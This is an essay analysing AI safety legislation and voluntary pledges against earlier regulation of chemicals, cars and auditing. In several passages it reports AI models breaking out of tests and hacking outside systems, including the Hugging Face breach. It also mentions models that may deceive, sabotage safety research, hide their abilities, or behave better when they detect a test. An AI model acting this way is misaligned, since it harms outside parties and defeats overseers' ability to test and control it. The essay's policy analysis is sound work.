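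Commerce may raise the computing, revenue and spending levels at which duties begin, but can't lower them. This makes sense if the worry is that ordinary models will soon need 10^26 operations, but not if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years a developer could match today's 10^26 model with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. That model would fall outside the FRONTIER Act but would still be above the threshold in Anthropic's draft.

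The FRONTIER Act's duties apply only to developers above its thresholds, but its preemption clause bars states from imposing their own disclosure or audit rules on anyone who builds an AI model. Raising a threshold would therefore free some companies from federal duties without letting states impose such rules on them instead.

Anthropic's draft is even more rigid in substance, because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argues that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". This is the most convincing criticism of the draft, because it applies even if every clause is right today. According to Hashim, Cimino responded to some of the remaining criticisms by pointing to future policy proposals. Congress would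 have to vote on those separately, with the preemption already in force.

Critics also want lower risk thresholds. Cimino answered that the draft took its figures of 50 people and $1 billion directly from California law, but agreed that it was probably time to revisit them. The figures match those in SB 53, where they mainly determine which risks a company must plan for and disclose. In the draft, they limit when the government can stop a model, so they restrict officials more than they do in SB 53.

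陈 correctly observes that no AI incident disclosed so far reached those figures, but the draft's test concerns the damage a model might do next. The Hugging Face breach could count as evidence of such a risk even though nobody died. Mowshowitz similarly notes that legislators now have real examples to argue about, where they once had only hypothetical ones. The FRONTIER Act uses the same two figures, so 陈's criticism applies to both proposals.

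### Anthropic's positions from June to November

Anthropic's draft is weaker than what the company has asked for in public. In June 2026, Anthropic published a policy framework and said it was time "to go beyond transparency" to binding regulation (Quartz, 2026). It wanted governments to be able to block dangerous deployments (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). It also wanted state rules to remain unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal.

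陈 writes that the June framework covered four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that might make the others worse. The draft addresses all four, but only the first three can justify blocking a model. The June framework would also have applied to a company that spent $1 billion a year on AI research, even if its revenue was small. Both documents let the government block a model in principle, but the draft adds conditions that make this difficult, such as a court that owes Commerce no deference.

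Some of the difference may have an innocent explanation. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices, and wrote that it didn't include everything Anthropic wants in law. Chief executive Dario Amodei did not propose placing outside evaluators inside AI companies until 12 September, 17 days before the draft's last edit, and Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn newer ideas like this into legislation. But these reasons don't explain the weak blocking power, which was part of the company's position from the start.

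陈 makes a different accusation, that the draft's rules would be cheapest for established companies to follow and would force newcomers to buy an expensive "ticket" to compete. The draft's $500 million revenue test makes this doubtful, since a newcomer could grow quite large before the main duties applied. The evidence fits an attempt to limit officials' power over Anthropic better than an attempt to burden its rivals.

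The baseline test gives a similar result for Anthropic. The company already publishes risk reports and lets METR examine its models, so the draft's requirement of an evaluation every 180 days, by an evaluator the company chooses, would change little except to make the practice mandatory. The draft's most significant new constraint on Anthropic is the possibility of a court order. The FRONTIER Act would add a licensed evaluator, unedited reports to the government, and a Secretary who can act the same day.

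Amodei has since gone further than the draft. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. The legislation would let the government block risky training, so it could intervene much earlier than when a release is about to cause mass deaths. The essay also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

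That waiting period would clearly pass the baseline test, because a company racing its rivals would be unlikely to wait two or three months voluntarily. It would also burden Anthropic far more than anything in the leaked text. But the essay doesn't specify what counts as "much stronger", who decides, or what happens to a company that doesn't wait. The September draft contains none of these ideas, and it would still require Commerce to win in court before stopping a model.

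## What happened after AI rules and pledges took effect

Neither federal proposal has become law, so nobody can yet compare its text with what companies do under it. That comparison is possible for several older pledges and laws, listed here roughly from least to most binding: the White House pledges of 2023 and 2026, a New York City law on hiring software, SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

### The 2023 White House commitments

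Seven AI companies made eight promises to the Biden administration in July 2023, and nine more companies had signed on by July 2024. The promises covered testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, sharing information about risks, marking AI-generated images and audio, and vaguer aims such as "protecting children". The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

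Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had done to keep their promises by the end of 2024. The team divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if documents it had published showed that it met the indicator, so press reports and leaks did not count.

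The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Scores also varied a great deal between promises:

| Promise | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated images and audio | 92% | Eight companies made no such models and got full marks anyway |
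| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, and none got full marks |
| Share non-public information with government (one indicator) | 13% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point |

These figures partly measure how much companies publish. A company with good security may not describe it publicly, since the details could help a thief. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, committed companies to publish anything. A zero for weight security therefore means that the researchers found no public evidence of it, and some of those 11 companies may have protected their weights well. Several of them also did little model development, so the promise barely applied to them.

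Some scores are too generous. The eight companies that made no image or audio models got all four points for marking such content without doing anything. Four points out of 30 is 13%, the same as Apple's entire score. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the promise was too vague to support a stricter test.

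The July 2023 text also applied only to models more powerful than any already released. A company whose models never surpassed GPT-4 could have argued that it had promised nothing. The version that eight companies signed in September applied to any new model more powerful than the company's own previous best, which closed most of that loophole.

We can't tell from the study how much of this conduct the pledge caused. Every company reported what its models could do, but customers would want to know that anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, most of the gap between the groups existed before anyone signed.

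The agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are more likely to be a result of the pledge. They came after it and had less obvious commercial value than publishing a model's capabilities. But the institute did not exist when the two companies signed the pledge, so its creation may have mattered more.

Researchers could now run a stronger test, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, while the other signatories face no such duty. If weight security scores have risen since 2024 among the companies SB 53 covers and stayed flat among the rest, that would be fairly good evidence that the law changed what companies disclose, but weaker evidence that the weights are safer.

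### The accord of September 2026

Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges be precise, fit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify what those companies do. The Trump administration's voluntary arrangements mostly don't allow public verification.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In early August the administration met leading developers at the White House, and they left with a voluntary framework for federal review of their models. The government kept the framework private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026), so outsiders can't check whether companies follow it.

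The accord of 29 September is at least public. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, then posted the two-page document online. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
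2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are fixed.

This structure is sensible, but the auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to show them to the government or the public. A board could receive a damning report without anyone outside the company knowing. Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the accord. It would help if that person could read the auditors' reports, but they still couldn't fine anyone.

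The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. A credible threat of legislation can make companies take a voluntary promise seriously. Trump weakened that threat the same day by promising never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had previously promised them. It is therefore hard to tell whether the accord caused later good behaviour. Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Both moves fit the third layer reasonably well, but Dario Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators before the accord, so Anthropic would probably have done something similar without it.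 A signatory that had announced no such plan before 29 September and hired an auditor afterwards would be better evidence that the accord had an effect.

OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. It may have acted out of caution, because of the attention its earlier hacking incidents had drawn, or with the White House meeting in mind. No law required the pause, so OpenAI could choose not to pause its next release.

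Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. That seems too strong, since outside evaluators can find real problems even when a company invites them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, said more modestly that relying on self-policing puts a lot of faith in the companies' intentions.

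Around the same time, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have required developers to give the government 45 days of pre-release access. That period differs from the one in the June order by about two weeks, but the larger difference is that the order is voluntary. A developer in a hurry could give the government a week of access, or none, without breaking the law. The bill would have removed that choice, so it would probably have passed the baseline test for any company tempted to rush. It would not necessarily have delayed every release by 45 days, because officials could have tested a model while the developer finished its own testing. A right of access alone also wouldn't let officials stop a release, whatever they found.

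### New York City's law on hiring software

Unlike the pledges, New York City's Local Law 144 is binding. The city passed it in 2021, and it took effect in 2023, before the frontier laws did. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

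The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 / 40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although using it might still violate older discrimination law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

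*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined compliance within months of the start of enforcement. For the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The study doesn't show how many of the 95% of employers without a posted audit report broke the law. Some don't use such software. Others use it in a way the law doesn't cover, since the city's rules apply only if the tool's output outweighs every other factor or overrides human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets that test, and they don't have to explain the decision. Still others may have broken the law. In each case, an outsider sees only a website with no audit report, which the researchers called "null compliance".

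Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also stop using the tool, decide that the law didn't cover it, or not publish the audit. Dropping the tool would be a success for the law, while the other two responses would be failures.

A later audit came closer to separating these explanations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases at the same companies that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the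 Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and the accuracy of its reviews.

If all 17 were real breaches, the department caught one in 18, or about 6%. That rate covers only companies it had already chosen to examine, so the rate among all employers must be far lower. If 3,200 employers used covered tools and the department examined 32 of them, an employer in breach would have a 1% chance of being reviewed and a 6% chance of being caught if reviewed, or 0.06% overall. The law allows a fine of up to $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. A year of daily use could in theory cost about $546,000, but the expected penalty would be only about $330. Raising the fine tenfold would raise the expected penalty less than properly examining a few hundred more employers.

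The department's enforcement was weak mainly because it rarely looked for violations itself. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists limited proactive enforcement among the audit's findings, along with inconsistent complaint intake and incomplete records. Complaints are a poor substitute for proactive enforcement because applicants rejected by software often don't know that software was involved. For now, Local Law 144 imposes real obligations mainly on employers who choose to comply, though this may change because the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

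### Why a lack of cases proves little

Before the Comptroller's audit, a city official could have cited the near-absence of violations as evidence that employers were complying. People will make the same argument about the frontier laws, which cover so few companies that years could pass without a case.

Let n be the number of companies a law covers, v the chance that each one breaks it in a given year, and p the chance that a breach leads to a case. If companies behave independently, the chance of a year with no cases is

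(1 − v × p)^n

If each of ten companies has a 2% chance of breaking the law in a given year, and the regulator catches 50% of violations, the chance of a year with no cases is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If each company instead has a 30% chance of breaking the law and the regulator catches only 5% of violations, the chance is 0.985^10, or about 86%. An observer who sees a year with no cases therefore learns almost nothing about which situation is real.

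Careful inspections would reveal much more. If auditors examined five of the ten companies and found every breach at those five, they would find at least one breach about 10% of the time in the first situation and 83% of the time in the second. The Comptroller did roughly this by examining companies that the city had already examined.

Other evidence is easier to collect. If an agency publishes how many inspections it carried out, how many complaints it received and how it handled them, outsiders can get some idea of p. If journalists or former employees are the first to report problems, that suggests official channels are missing things. Companies' conduct around a law's start date can also help. If several companies adopt a practice in the month before a duty begins, the duty is probably part of the reason.

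Enforcing an AI safety law requires knowing which companies it covers. New York's RAISE Act will give the state a list of large frontier developers through its ownership filing, which might otherwise look like mere paperwork. California's SB 53 creates no such list, so if a company never publishes a framework there, officials first have to work out whether its training runs and revenue exceeded the thresholds.

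### SB 53's first year

SB 53 has clearly produced documents. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, days before the law took effect, and the timing suggests that the legal duty had some influence. The law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment two months later, because that commitment was in a separate policy.

There is no official public count of critical safety incidents for 2026, because California's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. A low number in that summary would be hard to interpret, because the year's best-known incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, apparently fell outside the reporting duty. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Senator Scott Wiener regards this gap as a mistake. Because of it, California could receive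 no incident reports for 2026 even if every developer complied, and even though it was a bad year for containing AI agents.

The first prominent complaint came within six weeks of California's AI safety law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) gives both sides of the dispute.

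GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for such models, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not found this in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

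An outsider can't settle the question of autonomy, but OpenAI's handling of the wording looks like a weakness in its case. OpenAI called the framework ambiguous and explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. If that explanation changed the framework's requirements rather than only clarifying them, OpenAI also had to publish and justify a modified version. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who read the same documents, thought the original wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it.

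The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, which is ordinary practice for prosecutors. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials cleared OpenAI, are still investigating or never opened a case.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been much more active on the Hugging Face breach. His office opened a formal investigation in September. At the end of that month, the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had subpoenaed OpenAI. The subpoena sought details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, which also noted reports that a federal probe of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate.

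In mid-November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance and accuses it of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

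This is the most serious action California has taken against a frontier developer, but that alone doesn't make it a success for SB 53. Public nuisance claims are much older than SB 53, and California has used them against makers of lead paint. The accusation of deception could rest on SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk or on the state's general consumer laws, so SB 53's role depends partly on which statutes a court eventually applies. OpenAI had also disclosed the breach publicly in July, so the attorney general didn't need SB 53's reporting system to learn of it.

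SB 53 might still help the state indirectly. Lawyers could compare what OpenAI promised in its published framework with what investigators find in its records, and use any mismatch to argue that the company misled people. This would give the framework more force than SB 53's own $1 million penalty does. If a court rejects the public nuisance claim, the limits of SB 53 would matter much more. No developer is publicly known to have paid a penalty under the law so far.

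### The EU's first four months of enforcement

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month (Reuters, December 2026).

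California moved faster than the European Commission, even though its frontier law is weaker. Bonta went from opening an investigation to filing a lawsuit in about two months, while the Commission took four months from gaining its powers to planning an investigation. The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, whose enforcement staff were using their powers for the first time. They also have to work out what a new law means, whereas Bonta could use legal claims that courts have interpreted for decades. Still, a company deciding whether to take a risk this year would have had more reason to worry about enforcement by California than by the Commission.

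Unlike SB 53, the Commission's questions treat a model's escape from a test as a matter for the regulator even though nobody died. Some lawyers dispute that the AI Act supports the Commission's approach, arguing that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The hacks happened during tests, so the Act arguably didn't apply to them if the models weren't yet on the market.

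One of at least three possible replies is that the exemption depends on when each test took place. The exemption fits Anthropic's internal research model well, since the company was presumably not selling it. It would not fit a model that was already available to customers when the test began, so the Commission will need dates for each incident.

Another reply relies on the same article, under which the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The models did attack real companies. The Commission would have difficulty using this reply, however, because the Act defines such testing as something a developer does to gather data outside a laboratory or simulated environment. That definition assumes a deliberate choice, and an accidental internet connection does not easily fit it, since Anthropic's testers believed they were running a simulation. Still, it would be odd if a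 developer that planned a real-world test had more duties than one that ran one by accident.

The European Commission's guidelines say that duties on the most powerful models under the EU AI Act start at the first large training run, rather than at release. The Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed, also covers development. This reading fits the law's purpose better, because a model that can break out of a test is dangerous before anyone buys it. But the guidelines can't override the text of the Act, and the Court of Justice would have the final say on how to interpret it.

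The Commission could avoid part of the dispute by focusing on models the companies later released in Europe. It could check whether the companies' safety assessments took account of what happened in testing, as they plainly must once a model is on the market. Such a case would be easier to win, but it would do nothing about a company that tests a dangerous model carelessly and never releases it.

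The Commission could also lose an early case, or decline to bring one, because of timing, regardless of how well the company managed its risks. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before the Commission could impose fines, although the underlying duties had applied since August 2025. OpenAI might argue that it can't be fined for conduct before 2 August 2026. Models that were on the European market before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027.

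## Evidence from earlier technologies

AI rules are too new for anyone to know how well they work over a decade. Rules for chemicals, cars and aircraft have much longer records, and economists and official investigators have studied some of them closely. Six cases are especially useful because each helps answer a single question about AI laws, such as whether a pledge works without penalties or whether it matters who pays an auditor.

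### Responsible Care: a pledge without penalties

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, including companies with good safety records. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

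The association said the programme would improve its members' performance and, as a result, public opinion. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which it could do by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress every year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reported that it had never expelled one.

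King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using emissions data that federal law makes factories report. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Since a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, the researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and the type of chemical it made, and scored it by the difference:

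relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A factory with a positive score was dirtier than similar factories. Companies with worse scores were more likely to be members of Responsible Care when it began, perhaps because they had the most to gain from its good name. Members then improved no faster than other companies. After 1990, the yearly rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members.

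The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully have claimed a great improvement under Responsible Care. Only the comparison with non-members shows how little of that improvement was due to the programme. Claims about AI pledges need the same kind of comparison.

It is less certain that members did worse than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own past record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. But in later estimates that correct for which companies chose to join, members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants.

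The programme did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants and estimated that participation prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. Another method in the paper also found a benefit, but put it at only 0.66 per 100, so the size of the effect is doubtful. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and can kill its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A voluntary AI pledge may likewise work better against failures that would hurt the developer, such as the theft of its models, than against harm to outsiders.

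The association later added outside checks. In 2002 a vice-president of the programme answered its critics by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). Third-party certification became compulsory for members in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. An outside check of a company's procedures evidently isn't enough by itself to reduce emissions or accidents.

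Some self-regulation has worked. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credited the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, with making American reactors much safer. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which shut one of the plants down. Nuclear operators therefore had reason to fear a government penalty, even though the industry ran the programme itself. AI companies that sign a voluntary accord have less to fear if no law backs it.

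### The Clean Air Act: a standard beyond existing practice

Responsible Care let companies improve at their own pace, but the Clean Air Act of 1970 gave carmakers deadlines. It required new cars to emit 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxide by 1976. *Milestones*, a history by the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the limits as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbon, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxide per mile. The Senate passed the law unanimously and the House by 374 votes to 1, according to Indie Auto's *Was the Environmental Protection Agency run by ‘zealots’ in the early-70s?* (2024).

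No car on sale met these limits. Tom Cackette, a former California regulator, told the motoring publication Hagerty that the industry had to invent the technology if it didn't exist.

The history of the catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones, gives unusually good evidence of what carmakers would have done without the law. The engineer Eugène Houdry had built a rudimentary converter by the late 1950s, but carmakers did not install it. The government accused them of conspiring for years to keep such technology off the market, and the case ended in an antitrust settlement, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*.

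The law was also easy to enforce. A company needed an EPA certificate before it could sell a model, so officials tested cars before anyone bought them. The penalty for selling without a certificate was up to $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost. A carmaker was therefore very unlikely to gain from a breach, unlike an AI developer that faces a $1 million maximum for breaking its safety framework.

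Carmakers said they could not meet the limits in time. Earnest Starkman, a vice-president of General Motors, testified that fitting catalytic converters to all 1975 models might lead to a "complete stoppage" of production (Cry Wolf Project, *Clean Air Act of 1970*). Some objections were not self-serving. In 1973, a senator who had asked for a two-year delay to the nitrogen oxide limit also worried that catalysts might release sulphuric acid, and experts disagreed at the time about whether they would (Congressional Record).

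Carmakers won several delays:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| May 1972 | The EPA refuses to give carmakers an extra year |
| February 1973 | A federal appeals court orders the EPA to reconsider |
| April 1973 | The EPA grants the year but sets interim limits, with stricter ones in California |
| 1974 | Congress postpones the final limits after the oil embargo |
| March 1975 | The EPA grants another year, partly because of the sulphuric acid question |
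| 1977 | Congress moves the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and relaxes the nitrogen oxide limit to 1 gram per mile |

By 1975 officials were weighing health against fuel economy, car prices and the finances of an industry that produced 16% of the country's output, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record. An AI regulator would probably face similar pressure if much of the economy depended on a few developers.

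The law still changed cars greatly. The interim limits were strict enough that most American cars had catalytic converters from the 1975 model year. General Motors fitted them to nearly all its cars, and production didn't stop. Honda met the original 1975 limits with a new engine that needed no catalyst, which made it harder for American companies to argue that nobody could comply. Carmakers achieved the full 90% cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide about five or six years late. The original nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams was also a 90% cut, and the relaxed limit of 1 gram was a cut of about 75%.

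A strict rule can therefore be weakened and still impose a real obligation. The 1977 text was weaker than the 1970 text but required far more than the companies had planned to do, which a comparison of the two texts alone would not show. The episode also gives some reason to doubt developers who call a safety requirement impossible, though it doesn't show that every requirement is possible.

This case carries over to AI only where regulators can measure success. An official can measure a car's emissions in grams per mile in a laboratory, but no test gives the probability that a model will escape its developer's control. Congress could, for example, require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model within ten minutes, because an inspector could time the shutdown. Tests of a model's behaviour are easier to cheat. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in millions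 of diesel cars to detect emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model may also behave better when it detects a test, even if nobody designed it to.

### Asbestos: a power too hard to use

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA ban a chemical that presented an unreasonable risk, but the agency had to protect people "using the least burdensome requirements". Because of this condition, the agency's later attempt to ban asbestos failed, even though asbestos causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases.

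In 1979 the EPA announced that it was considering action on asbestos. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 the agency issued a rule that would phase out most asbestos products over several years. It estimated that the rule would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how the figure was calculated, and cost $450 million to $800 million. Companies that made or used asbestos sued, calling the ban the "death penalty alternative".

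A federal appeals court overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (5th Cir. 1991). The EPA had compared the ban only with having no new regulation. The court held that it should also have calculated the costs and benefits of milder measures, such as warning labels and stricter workplace rules, starting with the least burdensome. The agency could impose a ban only if it showed that no milder measure would reduce the risk enough.

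The court also looked at the cost of the ban for each product. On the EPA's figures, the whole rule would have cost about $2 million to $5 million per life saved. But banning asbestos pipe would have cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved, because it would have saved only about three lives. The average was low mainly because of brakes, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefit.

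Some of the court's objections were reasonable. The EPA had refused to assess the dangers of substitutes, even though plastic pipe also posed a cancer risk and there was credible evidence that replacement brakes might cause more road deaths. The judges wrote that they would otherwise have been "tempted to uphold" the ban on brakes. But the agency had already spent ten years on one of the best-studied poisons in the world, and if that wasn't enough, it had little hope of banning a less-studied chemical.

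The court sent the rule back to the EPA, which could have done the missing analysis and tried again. According to Rothschild (2024), the agency never again tried to use this authority to prohibit a chemical, and people long regarded the law as having no practical force. The agency chose not to try, but the required proof made another attempt look expensive and likely to fail.

A small part of the EPA's asbestos ban survived. The court later clarified that the EPA could ban products that companies no longer made, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The remaining ban covered flooring felt, several kinds of asbestos paper and any new uses. It required almost nothing of companies at the time, but it stopped these products from coming back.

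In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" condition. In 2022 the EPA proposed a ban on chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in use in the United States. The Environmental Defense Fund (2022) supported the ban but wanted some companies to have 180 days to comply instead of two years. The EPA issued the ban in 2024, 45 years after it first announced that it might act. By then American companies had abandoned most uses of asbestos, probably more because of lawsuits and workplace rules than because of the 1976 act.

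The case is a warning about the court procedure in Anthropic's draft bill, which would require the Commerce Department to prove an imminent danger before it could suspend a model. Commerce would have to prove less than the EPA did in one respect, since a 45-day suspension is much milder than a permanent ban on a material. But it would have far less evidence, perhaps a few weeks of tests on a new model compared with decades of medical records on asbestos. The judge would also owe the department no deference, whereas the Fifth Circuit owed the EPA at least some.

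### Gujarat: who pays the auditor

Plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily must hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, even though the written rules looked strict. Auditors needed certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

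Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions whose audits came from private firms, and randomly assigned about half to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
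3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, engineers also took readings at a random sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the true levels.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% did, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. Many reported readings were just under the limit, which would attract less attention than suspiciously low ones. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors presumably made up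 readings instead of taking them.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, from 29% of readings to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. Pollution at plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Those plants risked the most from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

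Of the six cases, this one has the strongest evidence about what caused a change, because the researchers chose the plants at random. But the four changes were introduced together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues did find some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also cautioned that the results might not apply to other industries or countries.

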